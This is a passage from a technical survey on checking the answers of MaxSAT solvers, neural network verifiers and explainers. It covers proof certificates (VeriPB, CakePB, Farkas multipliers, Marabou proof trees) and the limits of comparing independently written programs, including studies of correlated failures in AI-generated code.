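Proof checking would have exposed the error in the five MaxSAT solvers that agreed on a wrong optimum of 2. After recording a solution with cost 2, each solver would have had to prove that no solution has a cost of 1 or less. Such a solution exists, so there is no valid proof, and a checker would have rejected all five claims without comparing them.

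A branch-and-bound solver also has to justify each part of the search that it skips. Vandesande and colleagues give an example in which the cost is 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ + 6x₄ and the best solution so far costs 7. The solver has found that y₁ requires x₁ or x₂, and that y₂ requires x₃ or x₄. Any solution with both y₁ and y₂ would cost at least 3 + 5 = 8, so the solver can skip all of them. To prove this, it multiplies the first fact by 3 and the second by 5, adds the constraint that a better solution must cost at most 6, and divides by 5, which gives the constraint that y₁ and y₂ can't both be true.

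The full chain has three programs:

1. The solver writes the proof while it runs.
2. VeriPB checks the proof and rewrites it in a more detailed form that leaves nothing to search for.
3. CakePB checks the detailed proof against the original problem.

CakePB's developers proved that it accepts only correct conclusions, and that proof covers its machine code. If an error in the solver or VeriPB leads to a false conclusion, CakePB rejects the proof it is given, so neither program is part of the trusted base.

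Proof logging can also expose bugs that never lead to a wrong answer. Koops and colleagues found that the solver RoundingSat miscalculated a coefficient in one kind of step. The resulting constraint was true but weaker than intended, so no test of the solver's answers would have revealed the bug. Proof logging revealed it because the constraint in the proof didn't match the one in the solver's memory.

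### What it costs to write and check proofs

Writing a proof slows the solver down, and checking the proof takes more time. Koops and colleagues measured the slowdown and the checking time for the solver RoundingSat and two versions of the solver Sat4j on problems from the 2024 pseudo-Boolean competition. Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Certifying Pareto Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* for MaxSAT problems with several objectives to minimize at once, and Vandesande and colleagues did so for a branch-and-bound MaxSAT solver.

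| Study and solver | Extra time to write the proof | Checking time compared with solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Koops and colleagues, Sat4j with cutting planes | 2.6% (median) | 0.54 times (median) |
| Koops and colleagues, Sat4j with resolution | 9.7% (median) | 1.33 times (median) |
| Koops and colleagues, RoundingSat | 2.7% (median) | 1.43 times (median) |
| Jabs and colleagues, three algorithms | 14% to 29% (averages) | 19 to 48 times (averages) |
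| Vandesande and colleagues, MaxCDCL | 19% (median) | 43 times (median) |

Writing proofs takes a manageable amount of time in all three studies, although it slows a minority of problems much more than the median. For one problem in ten, MaxCDCL took more than 4.61 times as long with proof logging. Vandesande and colleagues suspect that the cause is one of its encodings, in which the number of terms to write grows with the size of the cost function.

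The studies differ most in checking. For RoundingSat, 10 of 555 proofs went unchecked because a program ran out of memory or disk space. For MaxCDCL, 210 of 695 proofs went unchecked, nearly all because VeriPB reached its ten-hour limit. Vandesande and colleagues consider the checking too slow for practical use.

The gap may narrow, because Koops and colleagues put much of their effort into faster checking, which the other two groups left for later. In one of their improvements, the solver records which constraints each propagation step needs, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. The resolution-based version of Sat4j doesn't record this information, and its slowest check took 338 times as long as solving.

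Only Koops and colleagues ran the complete chain. The two MaxSAT studies stopped at VeriPB, which nobody has proved correct. This difference matters in practice, because Jabs and colleagues reported, while preparing their experiments, a bug in VeriPB and bugs in the SAT solver they used.

VeriPB supports only one cost function, so their method uses another of its features, an ordering of solutions, to express that one solution is at least as good as another on every cost. It also depends on the proof loading this ordering in its first step and never changing it. VeriPB doesn't check either condition, so someone has to check them separately, which is easy to do by searching the proof file.

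### Farkas certificates

Neural network verifiers deal with real numbers instead of 0-1 variables. For linear constraints on real numbers, a certificate for "unsat" can be a simple list of multipliers. Take three constraints:

x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1

Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 2, which contradicts the first. The certificate is the list (1, 1, 1), meaning each constraint counts once in the sum. If the first constraint were x + 2y ≤ 2, the list would be (1, 1, 2), because y ≥ 1 would have to count twice.

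Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. Because the variables can be fractions, the proof doesn't need division or rounding. If the constraints have a solution, no multipliers work. For example, if the first constraint were x + y ≤ 2, x = y = 1 would satisfy all three, so a solver that wrongly returned "unsat" couldn't produce a valid list of multipliers.

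*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that a program can check such a list with exact fractions in time proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Checking one certificate is therefore fast, but a verifier may need to produce thousands of them because a neural network isn't linear.

### Marabou's proof trees

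A ReLU neuron is linear once it is known to be on (it outputs its input) or off (it outputs zero). The verifier Marabou splits a query into these two cases, then splits again on other neurons until the linear constraints in each case contradict one another. Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou to record this search as a proof tree. Each branching is a split on one neuron, and each leaf has its own Farkas certificate showing that its constraints are contradictory.

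A network of two neurons illustrates the method. The first neuron computes a = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), and the second computes the output, b = max(−2a, 0). The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ between −1 and 1. The query is whether the output can be between 0.25 and 0.5.

| Case | Constraint the case adds | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1 |
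| First on, second off | b = 0 | the query requires b ≥ 0.25 |
| Both on | −2(x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0 | −2(x₁ − x₂) is at most −2 |

The three leaves cover every possibility, so the answer is "unsat". The checker confirms that the root of the tree matches the query, that each split includes both the "on" and "off" cases, and that the multipliers at each leaf lead to a contradiction. If a verifier lost part of its search, as in one of the bugs that Zhou and colleagues deliberately added, a branch would be missing from the tree. If it computed a bound that was too tight, the multipliers at some leaf would not lead to a contradiction.

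Marabou also takes shortcuts that avoid splits. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its value before the ReLU is also at most 5. No list of multipliers can justify this step, because it depends on how ReLU works. The proof records such steps as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it follows one of a fixed set of rules.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues ran Marabou on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. It returned "unsat" on 113 queries, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query. Each leaf has one multiplier per equation, and each network has 300 ReLU neurons with at least one equation each, so an average proof would contain around four million numbers.

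Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the queries. The check failed at 77 leaves, spread over 16 of the 113 queries. Isac, Barrett and colleagues gave those 77 to the SMT solver cvc5, which confirmed each as "unsat" in under 20 seconds. The errors were therefore in Marabou's certificates and not in its answers, probably because of rounding. A failed check is a reason to re-examine an answer rather than evidence that it is false.

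These proofs cover only activation functions made of straight-line pieces, such as ReLU, so they could not have covered Marabou's later false guarantees on tanh networks and vision transformers. However, a user who required a proof would have rejected those guarantees. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) also describes proof production as compatible with only some of the verifier's features.

### A verified checker for Marabou's proofs

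The first checker for these proofs was part of Marabou. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker calculates with exact numbers, and they could prove facts about the same code they run.

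They proved three things about the code:

- If the checker accepts the multipliers at a leaf, the linear constraints there have no solution.
- Splitting a ReLU neuron into "on" and "off" never loses a solution.
- All eight rules for lemmas about ReLU neurons are valid.

They left the theorem that would combine these results for future work. It would state that whenever the checker accepts a whole tree, the query has no solution. Until someone proves it, a mistake in the code that walks through the tree, such as skipping a branch, could still cause the checker to accept a false proof.

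Exact arithmetic and verified code made checking much slower. On 90 queries about a robot's navigation network, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds. Both accepted every proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make the proofs easier, which is plausible because checking a Farkas certificate requires little arithmetic.

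Smaller proofs would help any checker. Marabou records many irrelevant lemmas. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) start from the contradiction at each leaf, trace which lemmas it depends on, and delete the rest. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. The method doesn't reduce the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

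The same group also built a new verifier, PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025). It combines Marabou with a SAT solver and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so users can check them with Carcara, a program from other developers. Carcara uses exact arithmetic but has not itself been proved correct. It accepted more than 99% of PICID's proofs. PICID gave one unsound answer, and the proof showed which steps could have caused it.

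### A certificate for a whole explanation

A certificate for an abductive explanation needs a proof that the set of features is sufficient and, for each feature in the set, an input showing that the feature is not redundant. For {3,4} in the four-feature example, the proof is the derivation of a contradiction from x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 and p = 0, and the inputs are (1,0,0,1) and (0,0,1,0). A proof checker can check the derivation, and anyone can check the two inputs by running the model on them.

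The deletion algorithm received two "unsat" answers while computing this explanation, but only the last one needs a proof. The algorithm doesn't drop any more features after that answer, so the last "unsat" query is about exactly the set it outputs. If the first "unsat" was false, the final set isn't sufficient either, and there is no valid proof that it is.

An explainer can therefore run the whole loop without proof logging, then solve the last "unsat" query again with logging on. Suppose a model has 100 features, the algorithm drops 90 of them, and every query takes one second. At the median rate for MaxCDCL, checking only the last proof would take 43 seconds, while checking all 90 would take more than an hour. In practice, the last "unsat" query may be one of the harder ones, since it leaves the most features free.

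VeriX+ compares the predicted class with each rival separately, so it needs up to nine proofs to explain one handwritten digit. At 106 seconds per proof, the Imandra checker would take about 16 minutes to check all nine, and the digit networks may well produce larger proofs than the robot's network did. When a query times out, VeriX+ keeps the pixel without having found an input that shows it matters, so the certificate would prove that the explanation is sufficient but not that it is minimal.

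A certificate for the contrastive explanation {1,3} would need one input and two proofs, one for each feature changed alone.

The solvers and verifiers described above certify single answers, and the explainer must turn those into a certificate for an explanation. PyXAI's own check of a sufficient set relies on random inputs, and VeriX+ uses Marabou's answers directly. ForML's plans include explainers with certificates. An explainer already has the counterexamples from its "sat" answers, so to produce a certificate it would mainly have to save them and add the final proof.

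### Valid proofs about the wrong model

A complete certificate can pass every check even though the explanation is false, as PyXAI's tie-breaking bug shows. In the two-tree forest, the model predicts 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, but the encoding counts ties as class 1, so it contains the constraint p ≥ x₁.

To certify {x₁} as an explanation of the input (1,1), the solver has to refute x₁ = 1 with p = 0. It adds up three inequalities:

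p − x₁ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ 1, −p ≥ 0

The sum is 0 ≥ 1, a contradiction that VeriPB and CakePB would accept. To show that x₁ isn't redundant, the explainer supplies the input (0,0), for which the real model predicts 0. All the checks succeed, yet the model predicts 0 for (1,0), so x₁ = 1 doesn't guarantee class 1. The checker reads the same formula as the solver, so it can't detect that the formula describes a different forest.

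The certificate is more useful for detecting the opposite error, a redundant explanation. For the input (0,0), the faulty encoding leads to the explanation {x₁, x₂}, and the explainer would offer (0,1) as evidence that x₂ matters. Running the real model on (0,1) exposes the mistake, because the prediction is 0, the same as for (0,0).

| Fault | Does the certificate expose it? |
|---|---|
| The solver returns a false "unsat" | yes, because no valid proof exists |
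| The explainer treats a timeout as "unsat" | yes, because there is no proof to check |
| The explainer prints {2,3} instead of {3,4} | only if the checker's query comes from the printed list |
| The encoding rules out a real counterexample | no |
| The encoding adds a false counterexample | yes, when someone runs the model on it |
| The model rounds its sums and the encoding doesn't | not if rounding creates the only counterexample |
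| The specification leaves out inputs that can occur | no |

Marabou has a similar gap inside the verifier. A preprocessing stage simplifies the network and the property before Marabou starts recording a proof. If preprocessing wrongly concluded that a neuron is always on, the proof would correctly cover the simplified network but miss the cases where the neuron is off. PICID uses the same preprocessing, and its developers also leave proofs of that stage for future work.

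### Proofs that cover the encoding

A proof can cover part of the encoding if the explainer gives the checker a description closer to the original model. Solvers often translate inequalities into clauses themselves, and Vandesande and colleagues made MaxCDCL justify one of the harder translations. The translation saves space by treating constraints such as these as the same:

12x₁ + 5x₂ + 4x₃ ≥ 6

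12x₁ + 5x₂ + 4x₃ ≥ 9

They are equivalent because no choice of 0-1 values makes the sum 6, 7 or 8. Proving that a sum can't take certain values is hard in general, but the solver builds the translation step by step and can prove the equivalence for each step from the ones before. Vandesande and colleagues write that methods for certifying simpler translations are already well known.

An explainer for random forests could use this to reduce the amount of its own code that must be trusted. It could give the solver the constraint that class 1 needs at least 51 of 100 votes and let the solver justify the clauses, instead of translating the vote into clauses itself. The tie-breaking bug would then be a 50 in place of a 51, in a single line that a person can read. The proof would still not cover the code that encodes the individual trees.

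To cover the trees as well, someone would have to define the model in a proof assistant and prove that the encoding matches it. The Coq project for certified forest explanations has begun this by defining how a forest computes its predictions.

*TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks in the proof assistant Lean as graphs of operations on arrays of numbers, and provides methods for checking verification certificates there. It describes verification of the full pipeline as still hard. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) does less in its export to Imandra, where the network is a function with no visible definition and whatever an outside verifier has established about it becomes an axiom. If the verifier is wrong, anything users prove from the axiom may be wrong too. The developers hope to import the network's definition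 and the verifier's proofs so that Desmartin and colleagues' checker can examine them.

A verified encoding would still depend on someone's definition of the model, and that definition can go out of date, as PyXAI's did when XGBoost changed how it stores the base score.

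## Independent reimplementation and comparing two programs

A second explainer can expose a faulty encoding, which a certificate can't, if someone writes it from the specification without looking at the first one's code. Testers run both programs on the same models and inputs and investigate every disagreement. In PyXAI's tied vote, for example, a second program with the right tie rule would have rejected {x₁} and given (1,0) as a counterexample.

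### What a disagreement shows and what agreement shows

When two programs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong or they follow different specifications. For example, a program that explains by features and one that explains by conditions, such as PyXAI, can give different answers about redundancy without a bug in either. Near-ties can cause similar differences if one program assumes exact arithmetic and the other follows the deployed model's rounding.

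A disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. If the question is whether a set of features is sufficient, the tester can run the original model on the counterexample that one program found. If the counterexample is false, that program has a bug, but the other program's answer could still be wrong because there may be a different, real one. With neural networks, the failing case may be too large for anyone to follow. Zhou and colleagues mention DelBugV, a tool that shrinks a network that triggers a verifier's bug until only a small part is left.

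Agreement between two programs is harder to interpret than disagreement. If both answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly, their answers match, so a tester who only compares the answers won't notice the error.

| | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs are wrong | 0.01% of inputs | 1% of inputs |
| The programs disagree | 1.98% of inputs | never |
| An answer they agree on is wrong | about 0.01% of the time | 1% of the time |

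If two programs each fail on 100 of 10,000 test inputs and their failures are independent, a tester would see about 198 disagreements and miss about one shared error. If the failures coincide, the tester would see no disagreements and miss all 100 errors. The second program then adds nothing, because an answer both programs give is as likely to be wrong as an answer from one.

Each disagreement between the two programs leads the developers to a fault that only one program has. Once they have fixed these, most of the remaining faults are in both programs, and further comparison can't reveal them.

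Programs with more detailed output are easier to compare. Two programs that both miscalculate a score will often produce different wrong numbers, so the tester still sees a disagreement.

### Comparing two explainers

Comparing explainers takes more care, because two different outputs can both be correct, such as {1,4} and {3,4} for the four-feature classifier. A tester who counted every difference as an error would report bugs that don't exist.

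The tester should check each output against the definition instead. If the first explainer returns {1,4}, the tester uses the second program to decide whether {1,4}, {1} and {4} are each sufficient. Each question has one right answer (yes, no and no). The tester then checks the second explainer's output with the first program in the same way.

Direct comparison is useful, however, when both programs use the deletion algorithm and test the features in the same order. Every query then has one right answer, and those answers determine the output, so two correct programs must return the same output. Comparing the outputs can reveal a bug that a check against the definition misses. In the toy run, a false "sat" at query 1 changed the output from {3,4} to {1,4}, which is still a correct explanation. A correct second program with the same feature order would return {3,4}, and the two logs would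 differ from query 1 onwards. The tester has to leave out runs with timeouts, since the slower program may keep a feature only because it ran out of time.

The complete list of explanations also has only one correct version, so when a model is small enough for both programs to list every explanation, the tester can compare the two programs' lists directly.

Comparing a second program with the first can reveal errors only in the layers they don't share. If both explainers read XGBoost files with the same code, both will misread the base score when XGBoost changes the format. If they have separate encodings but the same solver, a solver bug can affect both. They always share the specification, and a gap in it can mislead both programmers. A specification that only says "the majority wins" leaves out ties, so each programmer has to guess, and they may well make the same guess.

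### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have long asked how often independently written programs fail together. In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Their case for it depended on the versions failing independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), who repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, describe the original design. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote the same program in Pascal without communicating with one another. The program takes a set of radar points and checks 15 geometric conditions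 to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student received the specification, 15 example inputs with their outputs, and a function for comparing real numbers.

Each of the 27 versions passed the 200 random tests required for admission. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's. Each output had 241 bits, and one wrong bit counted as a failure.

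To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each version's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more versions would fail on the same input if they failed independently. For example, if three versions each fail on 1% of inputs, the chance that none fails is 0.99³, or 97.03%, and the chance that exactly one fails is 3 × 0.01 × 0.99², or 2.94%. The chance that two or more fail is the remaining 0.03%, or 298 inputs in a million. The 27 versions failed together significantly more often than independence would imply, so Knight and Leveson rejected it. In later work they traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

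Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed mathematically that this happens even if the students don't copy from one another, as long as some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version has a 50% chance of failing on any hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is a hundred times as often.

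Avižienis and some of his former students criticised the experiment, arguing that its development process was less rigorous than N-version programming requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had limited their conclusion to the program they studied. The reply is convincing within those limits. A stricter process might well reduce shared faults, but anyone relying on the independence calculation would need evidence that such a process eliminates them. But the critics were right that one small program written by students doesn't show how strongly failures coincide elsewhere.

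The experiment also relied on comparing programs, since it counted a failure only when a version's answer differed from the reference program's. A mistake that both programs shared would have counted as a correct answer.

### Programs written by language models

The main practical objection to N-version programming was its cost, since every version needed its own team. Coding agents, language models that write and run code on their own, have made extra versions cheap, but those versions may not fail independently.

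Ron and colleagues gave the original missile specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 admission tests. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs, using a new reference program that they had checked with 82 tests of its own.

On average, a version failed on 387 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 115 inputs, with a standard deviation of 11. Two or more actually failed together on 429 inputs, 29 standard deviations above the expected number.

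Even this understates the overlap, because the count treats an input the same whether two versions fail on it or forty do. Majority voting shows the overlap more clearly. There are 17,296 ways to choose three of the 48 versions. If failures were independent, at least two versions in the average trio would have failed together about 0.3 times in a million inputs. If exactly two versions had failed on each of the 429 inputs, the average would have been about one. The actual average was 131, so large groups of versions must have failed together on many of those inputs.

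Voting still cut the average number of failures by two thirds, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio, and 11,844 of the trios (68%) had no observed failures. The other 5,452 trios averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the single-version average.

Ron and colleagues found the same few kinds of bug in programs from different agents and in different languages, and traced most of them to weak parts of the specification. Writing the second version in another language is therefore not enough to make it independent. The models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the best available. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes could still cluster around the same difficult or ambiguous passages.

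One specification can't show how general this is. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 224 problems of the kind set in programming contests, with twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They compared programs in pairs. If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and another fails Fⱼ, independence predicts that they share

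Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T

failures. Two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests should share one. The real programs shared far more than this formula predicts, even when they came from different models, although different models overlapped less than repeated attempts by one model.

The researchers also calculated how much the overlap reduces the benefit of voting. They counted a program as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test for that problem. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to roughly 0.95, so the actual improvement was 44% of what was possible. When all the versions came from one model, it was less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt.

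Nogueira and colleagues also read the faulty code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same fault. A tester who looks only at which tests fail could mistake such programs for independent ones.

These figures somewhat understate how useful comparing programs is for testing. A vote among three programs gives the wrong answer when two of them fail together, but a tester who compares their outputs misses the fault only if all three give the same wrong answer. So an AI-written second explainer is useful for finding bugs, especially if a different model wrote the first. But agreement between the two explainers doesn't justify the 0.01% in the independence calculation.

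### Verifiers that share a library

The neural network verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple are not fully independent, because all three compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling bug in the library caused α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both splitting on neurons, to give the same wrong answer on all ten planted instances. Comparing only these two tools would therefore not have revealed the bug.

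Programs that share a library can still make different errors. SuperSimple's 14 wrong answers on SAT ReLU were all on formulas that have a solution. The other two tools made none of these errors, so the cause must be in SuperSimple's own code or in how it uses the library.

PyRAT is a better check on α,β-CROWN because it comes from a different group, at the French research institute CEA-List, and bounds a network's outputs with zonotopes, a type of geometric shape. On the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, both tools settled every instance and always agreed. This is stronger evidence for their 139 proofs than agreement between two tools built on auto_LiRPA, although the developers of PyRAT and α,β-CROWN could still have misunderstood the problem in the same way.

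Separately written verification tools can share an error if they use the same code to read the property they are checking. The verification competition states its properties in a file format called VNN-LIB. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of the format had no standard parser (the code that reads such files), so every team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. This should prevent many misreadings. But if several teams adopt the same parser and a bug in it misreads a property, their tools will all check the same wrong property and can agree on the result.

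### NNV and its Python successor

The 2026 competition included both NNV, a MATLAB verifier from Vanderbilt University, and n2v, its developers' Python rewrite of it. This was n2v's first entry. Neither tool gave a wrong answer in the main track, but how much their results confirm each other depends on how many instances both could settle.

| Benchmark | Instances | NNV, proofs | NNV, counterexamples | n2v, proofs | n2v, counterexamples |
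|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft equipment | 62 | 45 | 17 | 45 | 17 |
| Distribution shift | 72 | 49 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 130 | 47 | 80 | 38 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 93 | 12 | 0 | 32 |

On the equipment benchmark, both tools settled every instance, so they agree on all 62. On distribution shift, n2v settled every instance and confirmed all 49 of NNV's proofs. On collision avoidance, 139 properties hold. One tool proved 130 of them and the other proved 80, so at least 71 were proved by both (130 + 80 − 139). On CIFAR-100, n2v proved nothing, so it can't confirm any of NNV's 93 proofs. On SAT ReLU, neither tool proved any property, so their agreement on all 50 counterexamples doesn't test the soundness of their proofs.

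Rewriting a program in another language is a good way to catch coding errors. An off-by-one indexing error in MATLAB, where counting starts at 1, is unlikely to reappear unchanged in Python, where it starts at 0. But the two tools come from the same group and use the same mathematical methods, so an error in those methods would probably be in both. Both also offer conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, so if both returned "verified" on that basis, their agreement wouldn't be a proof.

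### Vibecheck, a verifier written with Claude Code

The runner-up in 2026 was vibecheck, by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. They built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name comes from "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and a language model writes the code. Bak describes the development on his blog.

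Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points in the main track, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, and also came second in the extended track. It settled 3,108 of the main track's 3,373 instances, with 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples, and gave no wrong answers. It won outright on the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples but lost points for one wrong answer. (No tool validly settled that instance, so α,β-CROWN's error was probably an invalid counterexample, not a false proof.)

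The lack of wrong answers is weaker evidence about vibecheck's proofs than about its counterexamples, because a false "verified" can go unnoticed. Its proofs are tested only on instances where a counterexample exists but vibecheck didn't find it. The results contain at least 22 such instances (14 on traffic signs, 6 on SoundnessBench and 2 on malware detection), and α,β-CROWN found the counterexample in each. Vibecheck left all 22 undecided, as a sound verifier should. But even if they were a random sample, 22 successes would only show with 95% confidence that vibecheck gives a false proof in less than about 14% of such cases.

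Comparing Vibecheck's proofs with α,β-CROWN's gives much more evidence. On 13 of the 24 main-track benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled every instance without an error. Vibecheck produced 1,286 proofs on those benchmarks, about two thirds of its total, and α,β-CROWN reached the same answer on all of them. If the two programs were fully independent, this would be strong evidence that the proofs are right.

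vibecheck probably isn't fully independent of α,β-CROWN. One of its techniques adjusts bounds in the style of α-CROWN, an earlier method from the same team. That team's code is public, and Claude may have learned from it in training, in which case vibecheck could have inherited some of its mistakes. The studies of AI-written programs show that different models repeat one another's errors, but they didn't test whether a model repeats errors from existing human-written code.

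Someone could test this directly with the original SoundnessBench, which includes the average-pooling networks that exposed auto_LiRPA's bug. The 2026 version is less suitable because its two networks contain only basic layers and ReLU neurons. If vibecheck reported "verified" on the planted average-pooling instances, it would have the same fault as auto_LiRPA. If it left them undecided, the test would show little unless vibecheck, unlike PyRAT, could prove some of the ordinary instances on the same networks.
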